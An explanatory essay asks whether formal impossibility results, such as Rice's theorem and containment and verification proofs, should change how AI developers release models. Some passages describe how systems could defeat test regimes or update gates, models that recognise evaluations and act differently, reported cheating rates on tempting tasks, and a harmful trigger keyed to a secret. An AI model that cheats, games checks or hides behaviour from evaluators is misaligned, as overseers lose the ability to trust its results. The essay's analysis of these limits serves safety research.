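# Should formal impossibility arguments about controlling AI change what labs and governments do?

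## What a proof of impossibility says

An impossibility result is a proof that no method can meet a stated set of requirements under stated assumptions. Logicians and computer scientists have proved such results about arithmetic, programs and computer networks since the 1930s. In recent years, several authors have applied them to advanced AI. Their theorems rule out procedures that would perfectly predict what an AI system will do, verify that it is safe, or contain it, which means keeping it from causing harm outside the environment it runs in. Researchers disagree about what these theorems imply for AI companies and governments.

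Suppose a company has tested a new model and plans to release it next week. A mathematician sends its safety team a proof that nobody can guarantee the model's safety, and the team finds no mistake in it. To decide whether to cancel the release, add safeguards or go ahead as planned, the company needs to know which systems the proof covers and whether any of its plans relied on a guarantee.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts the theorems that bear on AI into five groups. Three groups cover limits on what anyone can deduce from a system's description, infer from limited experience of it, or learn about its inner state from its outputs. The other two cover aims that conflict with one another and problems that would take too much time or memory to solve. The proofs about verifying and containing AI belong to the group on deduction, and they rest on a theorem about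 whether programs ever stop.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program is a finite list of instructions for a computer, and an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a program can express. A yes-or-no question is decidable if a single algorithm always finishes and gives the right answer for every input, and undecidable if no algorithm does. "Is this number prime?" is decidable because an algorithm can try dividing the number by every smaller number greater than 1. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, working separately, published the first proofs that some questions are undecidable in 1936 and 1937.

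The halting problem is to determine, from the text of a program, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Strachey (1965), a British computer scientist, had heard a proof of its undecidability from Turing in a railway carriage in 1953 and promptly forgot the details. He later published a version of his own, a few lines long, in a letter to a journal:

1. Suppose someone has written a checker T that takes any program, always finishes, and correctly returns either "stops" or "runs forever".
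2. Write a program P that begins by running T on P's own text. If T returns "stops", P goes into an endless loop. If T returns "runs forever", P stops at once.
3. Whatever T returns about P is wrong, so T cannot exist.

The program P contains the checker T. A different checker would fail on a different program. No single program makes every checker fail, because any one program either stops or runs forever, and a procedure that always gives whichever answer is right for that program is correct about it without examining it. Undecidability is therefore a property of the infinite collection of programs, not of any single program.

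Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result from stopping to almost any other question about what programs do. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property. "Non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. The property must depend only on which outputs a program produces for which inputs, so two programs with different text but the same behaviour either both have it or both lack it. "Never prints a password" is such a property, but "is shorter than 100 lines" is a property of the text and can be decided by counting the lines.

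Safety fits this description. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), explains why in reply to a proof about containing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. The argument starts with a harmless program that may or may not stop. A new program runs the harmless one on its first line and does something unsafe on its second, so it reaches the unsafe line only if the harmless program finishes. A checker that could determine, for every program, whether it ever does the unsafe thing would therefore solve the halting problem, and no such checker exists.

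CSER's researchers compare this with another tiny program, which prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Anyone can read it and see what it will do. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it concerns a method for arbitrary programs and this is a particular one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof. Rice himself wrote, just after his main result, that there would be "special methods for particular functions".

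A particular program can still be very hard to check. A short program that searches for whole numbers violating Fermat's Last Theorem will never stop, but nobody could prove that until the 1990s. CSER also warned that real AI systems may be complex enough to have consequences that nobody foresees in practice. Rice's theorem is no evidence that a given model is uncheckable, but the model may still be too hard for anyone to check in practice.

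Strictly, both theorems concern programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many internal states, so a program running on it without outside input must either stop or repeat an earlier state, and an observer could in principle wait to see which. But a machine with a million on-off components has 2^1,000,000 states, a number about 300,000 digits long, so this method has no practical use.

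### What a verifier can still do

A verifier is a procedure that checks whether a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. A verifier is sound if it never approves an unsafe system, and complete if it never rejects a safe one. It is easy to get soundness alone by rejecting everything, or completeness alone by approving everything. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that always finishes and is both sound and complete for all programs. A developer can keep soundness by letting the verifier return "unknown", but its usefulness then depends on how often it does so for the systems people want to check.

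Programs can often be proved to halt in practice. *Solving the Unsolvable* (Vardi, 2011) describes Terminator, a tool that tries to do this. Terminator isn't guaranteed to finish, but it handled a large number of real programs and found subtle errors in Microsoft software. Vardi attributed this success to the fact that most real programs that stop do so for simple reasons, because programmers almost never think of deep ones. But training sets the billions of numbers inside an AI model, and no programmer chose them for a simple reason, so Terminator's success on human-written code is weak evidence that a similar tool would do well on a model.

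When algorithms can solve a problem, but perhaps only slowly, the hardest inputs can also be much harder than the usual ones. A problem is NP-hard if an algorithm that solved it quickly on every input could be used to quickly solve every problem whose answers are quick to check. Nobody has found such an algorithm. One NP-hard problem is Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Industrial programs for solving it perform impressively, as Vardi noted, because the worst cases seldom come up in industry, but they come up more often when somebody looks for them. Brcic and Yampolskiy treat safety as a search for worst-case guarantees against an ideal adversary. That standard is reasonable for a chatbot that thousands of people are trying to trick, but severe for a tool that one office uses to sort invoices.

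A single transcript in which a model gives forbidden instructions proves that the model can give them, but proving that a model has no flaws requires accounting for every possible input. Developers can't test every input one at a time, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^4,699 different prompts just 1,000 fragments long. Similarly, running a program until it stops proves that it stops, but no amount of waiting proves that it never will. A claim that a system has no flaws therefore needs a proof about how the system works. Without one, its developers can only make a claim about probability.

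Engineers who run into a result like this usually change the problem. They have several ways to do so, each with a cost:

- They restrict the class of systems. A commenter in the forum thread *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* gave the example of Coq, a language whose built-in checks accept only programs that are certain to stop. Its users lose the freedom to write other kinds.
- They reject some safe systems. A sound verifier that returns "unknown" turns away programs that would have done no harm.
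- They accept some error, as anyone does who relies on a spam filter.
- They bound the time or the inputs. A checker can establish that a program does nothing unsafe in its first million steps, which leaves the later steps open.
- They add randomness. A procedure that flips coins can sometimes succeed with probability one where no fixed procedure is certain to succeed.

### Agreement among computers that may crash

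Designers of computer networks have worked under an impossibility theorem since 1985, when Fischer, Lynch and Paterson published *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*. The theorem concerns a group of computers that must all settle on the same value, 0 or 1, as databases must when they either all record a transaction or all discard it. Most of the assumptions make the task easier. The network delivers every message correctly and exactly once, at most one computer crashes, and none behaves maliciously. But a message may take any length of time to arrive, and the computers have no shared clock, use no randomness, and cannot tell a crashed computer from a slow one. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no protocol can guarantee a decision under these conditions. Any protocol that permits both outcomes and never lets two computers settle on different values has some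 run in which no computer ever settles.

The proof shows that the network can postpone the decision forever. A situation is open if both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes. At least one starting situation must be open. The starting situations can be arranged in a row that runs from one leading to 0 to one leading to 1, with a single computer's input changing at each step. If none were open, then somewhere in the row a situation leading to 0 would be next to one leading to 1. If the one computer whose input differs crashed before sending anything, the other computers would face identical circumstances in both situations and would have to settle on the same value in both, which is a contradiction.

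An open situation can also stay open. If delivering some waiting message always closed the question, there would be a point at which the outcome depended on whether that delivery came before or after one other step. If the two steps happen at different computers, their order makes no difference. If they happen at the same computer, that computer might then stop responding, and the others would have to decide with no information about the order. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so some order of events delivers the message and leaves the question open. Repeating this for each waiting message in turn gives a run in which every message arrives and no computer crashes, yet the protocol never reaches a decision, because it has to allow for a crash.

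Fischer and colleagues added that engineers could still "solve" such problems in practice by using more realistic assumptions about timing or weaker requirements, and engineers later did both.

A designer who uses timeouts drops the assumption that messages can be delayed without limit. A computer that receives nothing from a partner for a set time proceeds as if the partner had crashed. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer worked out how little a designer has to assume for this to work. It is enough that message delays have a limit the designer does not know, or a known limit that holds only after some unknown time. Under either assumption, their protocols never produce disagreement, however late messages arrive, and they reach a decision once the limit holds. The protocols need at least 2t + 1 computers to tolerate t crashes.

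Randomised protocols still allow unlimited delays but give up fixed rules and the certainty of finishing. Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, had answered an early announcement of the theorem with a protocol for N computers of which t, fewer than half, may crash. In each round, every computer sends its preferred value to all the others and waits for N − t such messages. If more than N/2 of them carry the same value, it sends out a proposal for that value, and otherwise it sends a blank. It then waits for N − t of these second messages. If more than t of them are proposals, it settles on the proposed value. If fewer are but there is at least one, it adopts that value as its preference, and if there are none, it flips a coin. Ben-Or proved that, with probability one, enough coins eventually fall the same way for the computers to agree, even if an adversary who knows everything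 about the system chooses the order of events. He acknowledged that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially. On average, five coins all match once in 16 tries, and fifty coins once in about 560 trillion.

Aspnes's *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* explains that the theorem still holds for protocols that flip coins. Runs that never finish exist, but together they have probability zero. No protocol can eliminate them, because if one finished in every run, a designer could replace its coin flips with a fixed sequence and get a deterministic protocol that always finishes, which the 1985 proof rules out. Aspnes also shows why designers relax only the guarantee of finishing. Any disagreement would occur after finitely many coin flips, so a protocol that allowed one would produce it with probability above zero.

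Large companies run their systems on these ideas. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a Google service that thousands of machines use to establish which of them is in charge. It usually runs on five computers, three of which must be working. Its protocol, Paxos, prevents disagreement without any assumption about timing and needs clocks only to ensure that the computers reach a decision. When the leading computer failed, the others typically elected a new one within seconds, though some elections took as long as 30 seconds. In Raft, another such protocol, each candidate for leader waits a random time, such as 150 to 300 milliseconds, before trying again, which makes split votes rare, according to *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (2015). In a 2007 prize citation, the conference DISC credited the paper by Dwork, Lynch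 and Stockmeyer with giving practitioners the right tool for building fault-tolerant systems.

The theorem changed designs without stopping the work. Engineers stopped promising a decision under all network conditions and designed their systems to preserve agreement at all times. This sacrifice was tolerable because a 30-second election is a nuisance, whereas two computers that both act as leader can corrupt the data they share. AI developers may not find such a tolerable sacrifice. The obvious candidate is to withhold every model that a sound verifier fails to approve, but if the verifier nearly always returns "unknown", they would release almost nothing.

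### Three tests for an impossibility result

Anyone who cites a theorem as a reason to treat AI differently should be able to answer three questions about it. The first is whether its assumptions hold for the system at hand. The 1985 theorem does not apply to a network whose delays eventually stay within a limit, and most of the engineering that followed depends on that fact. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some theorems about AI are too specific to apply widely and that others depend on unstated assumptions. Their table of results includes Yampolskiy's own argument that AI is uncontrollable, which they mark as less than rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions".

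It also matters whether the result still holds when perfection isn't required. Rice's theorem does not rule out a checker that is right about 99.9% of the programs its users care about, and the 1985 theorem no longer applies if a decision with probability one is good enough. Brcic and Yampolskiy concluded that the results about deduction "deny 100%-guarantees for security", which is a narrower claim than that security is impossible. A theorem that ruled out even a 99% chance of success would deserve far more weight.

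Whether Rice's theorem should change a decision depends on whether the decision relied on certainty. If the company with a release planned for next week based its decision on test results, safeguards and monitoring, all of which leave some risk, the theorem gives it no new reason to wait. But if the company had promised a regulator a scanner that could certify any model as safe or unsafe without error, it would have to withdraw the promise. It could then build only systems of a kind that someone knows how to prove safe, or tell the regulator how much risk it proposes to accept.

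## The proof that a superintelligent machine cannot be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to a machine far more intelligent than any human. The theorem concerns whether experts could ever be certain that releasing such a machine would be harmless, assuming it is already in a perfect enclosure where it can harm no one and they can test it. This claim is narrower than the title suggests, because it leaves open whether an enclosure could hold the machine. Many press reports presented the result as showing that nobody could build a complex AI system without unintended consequences.

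### Harm, Control and HaltHarm

Alfonseca and colleagues treat the machine as a program R that receives data D about the state of the world and acts on the world through its output. They define a function Harm(R, D) that returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans, and FALSE otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), calls Harm and blocks the run if the answer is TRUE or allows it if the answer is FALSE. Control is only as reliable as Harm, so showing that Harm cannot exist is enough to show that Control cannot work.

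The proof uses a version of the two-line construction that CSER described in its reply. This program, HaltHarm, takes any program T and any input I, runs T on I in isolation, and then runs a short routine that hurts people. If Harm were given HaltHarm as the program and (T, I) as the data, it would return TRUE exactly when T stops on I. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do, so Harm cannot exist.

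HaltHarm is one fixed program, and only its data change. So a single program can be impossible to check on arbitrary data if it runs whatever programs the data describe. To extend this result to a superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine must be able to simulate any program, because both it and the world are arbitrarily complex. They also assume that the machine's programming language includes a harmful operation.

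A machine can meet these assumptions and still be checkable. Consider a program that simulates any program it receives, prints the number of steps the simulation took, and has no instruction to do anything else. Its language may include harmful operations, but anyone who reads the program can see that it only prints numbers. To be uncheckable in the way HaltHarm is, a machine must also act on the results of what it simulates.

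The theorem also depends on a demanding definition. A machine is "containable" if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A gate that blocks every run, or every run that no one has proved harmless, prevents harm but fails this definition because it also blocks harmless runs. Alfonseca and colleagues thus require a verifier that is both sound (it allows no harmful runs) and complete (it allows all harmless ones). The theorem doesn't apply to a developer who gives up completeness, but the AI becomes less useful. In their extreme example, people shut the AI in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and forgo its benefits.

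The proof first appeared in a preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, in which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) called containment impossible in principle. In the journal version, they wrote "total containment" instead and conceded that, at best, people would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful.

Undecidability doesn't determine a checker's error rate. A checker that always answers must be wrong about infinitely many programs, because a finite number of mistakes could be corrected with a list of exceptions, giving the perfect checker that the proof rules out. But infinitely many programs can be a tiny share of all programs. There are infinitely many square numbers, yet they make up only 0.1% of the first million whole numbers. The error rate also depends on how often each program comes up, which the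 proof doesn't address. The claim that the rate can be made "arbitrarily small" is true in a weak sense. For any given mix of programs, some finite list accounts for 99.9999% of those the checker receives, and a table of correct answers for that list exists, though it may be that nobody knows how to write it.

Alfonseca and colleagues compare the difficulty of the problem to that of finding "busy beavers". Among simple machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most marks on a blank tape before it stops. When they wrote, mathematicians knew the busy beavers only for machines with up to four states and could not yet analyze about 40 five-state machines. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. People can settle a particular size, but no algorithm can find the busy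 beaver for every size. As the machines grow, the methods must become more complex without limit, and an AI model has vastly more states than any of these machines.

Alfonseca and colleagues also point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events that transmits missile launch codes. People use their phones anyway, with good reason. Whether they could be as confident about a superintelligence is "not obvious", in the paper's words, and computability theory cannot settle the question.

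### A machine that does not run arbitrary programs

In a reply of February 2021, CSER's researchers distinguished particular programs from arbitrary ones. They also challenged the assumption that a superintelligent AI would run arbitrary programs as subroutines. Designers could build an AI that does not, they argued, and it could still surpass people at every task they routinely face. Alfonseca and colleagues had quoted Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. CSER's researchers agreed but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that people could carry out any program by hand but choose which ones to carry out for reasons, so nobody thinks of people as unpredictable in principle.

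The two groups disagree about how general a useful machine must be. Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricted programs, which engineers already verify for uses such as train scheduling. They argued that work on epidemics, poverty and climate change requires a fully general programming language and the state of the world as input, so a restricted machine would be useless for it. They gave no proof of this, and a machine could design a vaccine using only programs with time limits.

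CSER's reply shows that the theorem need not apply to a carefully designed machine. But developers are building many systems that lack such a design. AI agents now write code, call tools and propose changes to their own components, as Moser, Frolov and colleagues observe in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026). A coding assistant that couldn't run new programs would lose much of its value, but its developer can still limit how long each program runs and which files and networks it can reach.

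### Building only from parts that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose making such limits part of the design. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a given standard. They would start from a finite set of components proven to meet the standard and combine them only by operations that preserve this property. This yields infinitely many systems that also provably meet the standard.

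An ordinary neural network already has one of the desired properties. It always halts, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations. A developer could in principle check its output for all 2^L possible inputs of L bits, but even a short prompt has far too many possible values for this to be practical.

Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each of the network's outputs, and the system replaces any it rejects with a prepared acceptable one. The combined system can never release anything the judge would reject, whatever the network computes. In their example, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and a final step forces the number to lie between 0 and 1. This works perfectly because the specification is simple. If the outputs are programs and the specification is "harmless", the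 judge has to determine what each program would do, which is the harming problem again. A judge that never accepted a harmful program would have to reject some harmless ones. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

Agents create another difficulty because they run a language model repeatedly in an outer loop that may have no cap. The model itself writes one word fragment at a time, and developers cap the number of fragments in case it never produces an end marker. In an earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo and colleagues suggested a counter that forces the whole agent to a final state after a tractable number of steps, such as 2^80. A computer performing a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to reach that limit. They also noted that halting makes it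 decidable whether the system is aligned, but doesn't ensure that it is.

Critics of this approach can reply that a question about a finite machine may have an answer that nobody can find in time. Checking a finite system against an elaborate specification can be PSPACE-hard, which means at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Nobody knows a fast method for such problems. Pérez-Acle (2026) proved in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that an always-correct checker for programs with m bits of memory needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of them, and roughly m bits of memory itself.

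A single proof that covers all finite machines is also impossible in general. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. An algorithm that could confirm every true safety statement about all possible finite hardware would contradict his theorem. Exhaustive search still works, in principle, for any single configuration. A company that runs one model on known hardware needs only a feasible check of that model, and a worst-case theorem does not show whether the model is one of the hard cases.

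### Systems that rewrite themselves

A system that passes every check may later change itself. If a rule rewrites programs so that the new program's behaviour depends only on the old one's, then whether a program stays safe after the next rewrite is a property of its behaviour. If some programs stay safe and others don't, Rice's theorem applies, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will stay safe. A second AI supervising the first would face the same limit. If it could also rewrite itself, the same question would arise about its own reliability after the next change.

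Some systems can remain certified while they continue to change. Suppose a program prints the number 1, and each rewrite makes it print the next whole number. Its behaviour changes every time, but it is easy to prove that it will never print a letter. As with fixed programs, the theorem rules out a general method but doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems. A developer can also pause a system after each change and check it again before restarting it, though this causes delays.

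Moser and colleagues studied the gate that accepts or rejects each proposed update, and proved that no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The proof follows Strachey's. For any such gate, they construct an update that performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate can sort updates correctly if it evaluates a limited number of them and measures only what each does within a time limit. An update that tries to run the gate inside itself then runs out of time. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person, although that is no evidence that a person would judge better.

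A time limit can hide a loss of ability even when nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose that a program can solve all 100 tasks on a test, but too slowly for any to count, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program solve one of the slow tasks within the limit and fail another altogether. The measured score rises by one each time, so the gate accepts every update. After 50 updates the measured score is 50, but the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from 100 to 50. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

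### Tests that a system can anticipate

Another argument in this family concludes that any finite programme of testing can fail completely. Suppose a checker tries a finite set of inputs at each stage and approves every system that behaves properly on all of them. Someone who knows the sets in advance can write a system that behaves properly only on those inputs, and can rewrite it at each stage to match the next set. The checker then approves an unsafe system at every stage.

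This construction works only because the tests come first. If the developer freezes the system and then draws new tests at random, the same system fails almost immediately, because it misbehaves on nearly everything. A system that misbehaves on a share p of inputs passes n independent random tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, it has about a 0.7% chance of passing 500 tests. If p is one in a million, the chance is above 99.9%. Random tests can therefore show that failures are uncommon, but not that there are none.

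Moser and colleagues also proved that making random choices doesn't help a gate that must be right with a probability of at least two-thirds about every possible update, however deeply the update's flaw is hidden. This doesn't rule out random testing, which offers a weaker guarantee. The researchers also note that keeping a gate secret protects it only against particular attackers, and that whoever proposes updates can gradually learn to predict its decisions from earlier ones.

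The formula also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the inputs the system will meet in use. A model that recognises tests undermines this assumption, because it can behave well on anything that resembles a test, even without advance access to the test set. Drawing more test-like inputs at random then measures only its behaviour on test-like inputs. This is the original construction with the model's guess in place of the known test set. The error can go in either direction, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' ability to recognise tests, explains. A model may behave well because it has recognised a test, or badly because it has inferred that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

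Evidence on current models is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding one line that described the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice called it very tentative.

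In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI found a gap in the other direction. They compared how AI agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in real use, and all six models they studied did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was measuring did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved its performance in opposite directions.

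Knowing that a model recognises tests is not enough for a developer to tell whether its results look too good or too bad, and it can correct them if it also knows the size and direction of the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three recent models. Anthropic published little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison would help, but it requires data from real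 use, and a developer has little of that before release.

### What a cautious gate gives up

A developer can check each program a model writes before running it, instead of certifying the model itself. Pérez-Acle analysed a checker of this kind. It may read the program and run it for any length of time, but it must support each verdict with evidence that a machine can verify in finite time. He considered three rules for the programs: never perform a forbidden action, never let published output depend on a secret, and always answer eventually.

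For the forbidden action, the gate can eventually catch every violation by running the program and watching, but it cannot clear every safe program. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, which he describes as an open problem, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The other two rules are harder to check, because no gate can confirm either all the compliant programs or all the violations.

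He also proved that every sound gate fails to approve at least one safe program about as long as the gate's own checking code. The program searches for evidence that the gate approves it, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. A sound gate can never approve this program, so the program searches forever and does nothing else. The developer loses nothing when the gate rejects it, because it is useless. The developer's loss depends on how many useful programs the gate rejects, and the theorem doesn't give that number.

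Pérez-Acle's simulations in a toy programming language give some idea of how many programs sound methods can certify. They certified 98.2% of all 483,641 programs of one to four instructions as never performing the forbidden action. For the rule about secrets, they certified 42.6% of the programs whose status he could establish. He also tested a much cruder gate on small finite machines. It approves a machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, and it approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but 47.3% of those with five.

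He then generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, a test that ran each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none. He concluded that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". Random instructions are a poor model of code written by a trained AI, so these percentages do not apply to real agents, least of all to a model that is trying to get past the gate.

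Programs written to defeat a gate gave very different results. Pérez-Acle tested eight gates on a time-limited version of the task, each against a program built to do the opposite of what that gate predicted. The gate that ran the program for the full time allowed was always right, and the seven faster gates were always wrong. So in the worst case, a check that is always right cannot be much faster than running the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the forbidden action has no effect.

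Engineers already use gates that work within these limits. The Linux operating system checks small extension programs, written in a format called eBPF, before running them in its core, and rejects any it cannot prove safe. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum limits the computation in every transaction. Neither system has to classify all programs correctly. Pérez-Acle shows that a gate can work if some checkable list includes every program the gate must allow and none that it must refuse.

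### Applying the proofs to a release

Suppose a company plans to release an agent next week that can write code, send email and make payments. These proofs rule out a general procedure that would certify any version of the agent, for any use, after any update. The company can still have a sound gate for some of the agent's actions, which could block every payment that lacks a signed approval and every program that its checker cannot prove harmless. Pérez-Acle advises basing such rules on something the system visibly does, such as publishing a signed attestation before it acts, because a finite record can establish that it did so. The company should then measure how many harmless actions the gate blocks, since users who lose too much work will press for exceptions.

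Much of what the agent does, such as giving advice or wording an email, has no precise specification, so the company has to rely on tests and monitoring for those tasks. It should choose the tests after it has frozen the model, make them as similar as possible to real use, and repeat them after each update. If it estimates from the tests that one session in 10,000 will have a serious failure, and it expects a million sessions a day, it should plan for about 100 serious failures a day. Whether to release the agent then depends on how much harm those failures would do and how many the company could catch in time, and undecidability doesn't affect either.

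## Proofs that allow for some error

A company that already expects about 100 serious failures a day can answer the proofs about halting by saying that it never asked for certainty. Several newer results are meant to hold even when some error is allowed. They have to account for two kinds of error. A system may fail on a small share of its inputs, and a verifier may give the wrong verdict on a small share of systems. A theorem can allow for the first kind and still apply only to verifiers that are never wrong.

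### A verifier that is sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once, although any two of the three are possible. "Fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the system. The system may sometimes fail, since it counts as aligned if its score is within a stated tolerance of perfect, but the verifier must always be right about whether the score is high enough.

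Her example is a system with a single parameter, a threshold θ between 0 and 1. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. The right output is always 1, and the system counts as aligned if it gives that output for at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between 0.04 and 0.06.

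Suppose a verifier tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and both systems output 1 every time. A sound verifier can't approve the second system, so it must also reject the first, along with every other aligned system. More queries reduce this loss. Any n queries divide the range into n + 1 intervals, at least one of which has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems lies in the middle of that interval, systems in the interval give the same answers on both sides of the boundary. The verifier must then reject aligned systems across a width of at least 1/(2(n + 1)), which is 0.05 for nine queries and 0.0005 for 999.

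The proof fixes the queries first, then places the boundary where those queries perform worst. A real verifier has the specification before it starts. If the boundary is 0.05, a single query at 0.05 returns 0 for every misaligned system and 1 for every aligned one, except the system whose threshold is exactly 0.05. Even without the boundary, a verifier could use each answer to choose the next query, halving the interval containing θ each time. Nine queries would locate θ to within 1/512.

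The verifier could also settle the question at once by reading θ instead of the outputs. Agarwal's proof assumes that a verifier must treat two systems alike if they give the same answers to all its queries. This is true only of a verifier that sees nothing but outputs, such as an outside tester who can use a model only through a chat window. The company that trained the model can read every parameter.

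Reading the parameters of a large network is much less informative. In a common type of network, each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Once a checker knows which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to analyse. But k units have up to 2^k patterns of on and off, each with its own formula. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-hard, and another of Agarwal's theorems builds on that result. Transformers, the design behind current language models, are no easier to check. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues that, for a simplified kind of transformer, the memory needed to check a simple property grows exponentially with the size of the model in the worst case.

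Agarwal also proves an undecidability result for architectures that can carry out any computation. She says it doesn't cover deployed language models, because they have finite numerical precision and a fixed context window, the amount of text they can take in at once. Her NP-hardness result does cover them, but it gives no running time for any particular model. Even Großmann, who is sceptical that anyone can solve alignment, calls these "general worst-case results".

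Agarwal tested a fast method that reads the parameters. She trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The method calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could take over a whole box of inputs, so it can certify infinitely many inputs at once, which no list of queries can do. It certified a box covering 49% of the target region but not the next one, which covered 64%. The network was right on only 95% of a grid of points, so part of the uncertified area may really have been unsafe. A slower method could have settled this. The 32 units divide the plane of inputs into at most 529 pieces, and a computer can check each one exactly, but a large model has far too many pieces for that.

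Her advice to developers is useful whether or not they accept the theorems. Anyone who makes a safety claim should state which of the three properties they have given up, which inputs and error rate the remaining guarantee covers, and what lies outside it.

### Tolerances smaller than a single input

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) makes the stronger claims that checking a system's safety is intractable even if some error is acceptable, and that safe systems are so rare that training will never find one.

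The first claim is that verification is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has evidence that anyone can check quickly, such as one input on which a system does harm. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and nobody knows a fast method for them. Yao starts from a logical formula with m variables, each true or false. He builds a system that takes m bits as input and behaves safely exactly when the formula is true for those values. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true in all 2^m cases, and deciding that is a standard coNP-complete problem. If the formula is ever false, the system fails on at least one of the 2^m inputs. A verifier that could distinguish an error rate of zero from one of 2^−m would therefore solve the problem.

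The tolerance in this theorem has to be below 2^−m, which is a single input's share of all possible inputs. A system within that tolerance can't fail on even one input, so the theorem is still about perfect safety.

Yao applies the theorem to a target of one failure in a billion, which he places in the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system. But one in a billion is below 2^−m only if m, the number of input bits, is 29 or less. A system with 29 input bits has about 537 million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. The theorem doesn't cover that target for systems with more input bits. It may still be hard to decide whether an error rate is just above or just below a tolerance larger than 2^−m, but enough random tests will catch a system whose error rate is well above it.

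Yao focuses on worst cases because, he argues, a capable AI with bad aims would search for situations where safeguards fail. That is a good reason to worry about the worst inputs to a given system, but the theorem is about the worst systems to verify, and a company only has to verify the ones it trains. To show that no alignment method removes the difficulty, Yao describes a system whose harmful behaviour depends on a secret cryptographic key. As defined, it does harm on about half of all inputs, so ten random tests would expose it more than 99.9% of the time. A trigger that worked on one input in 2^100 would be a much more serious problem.

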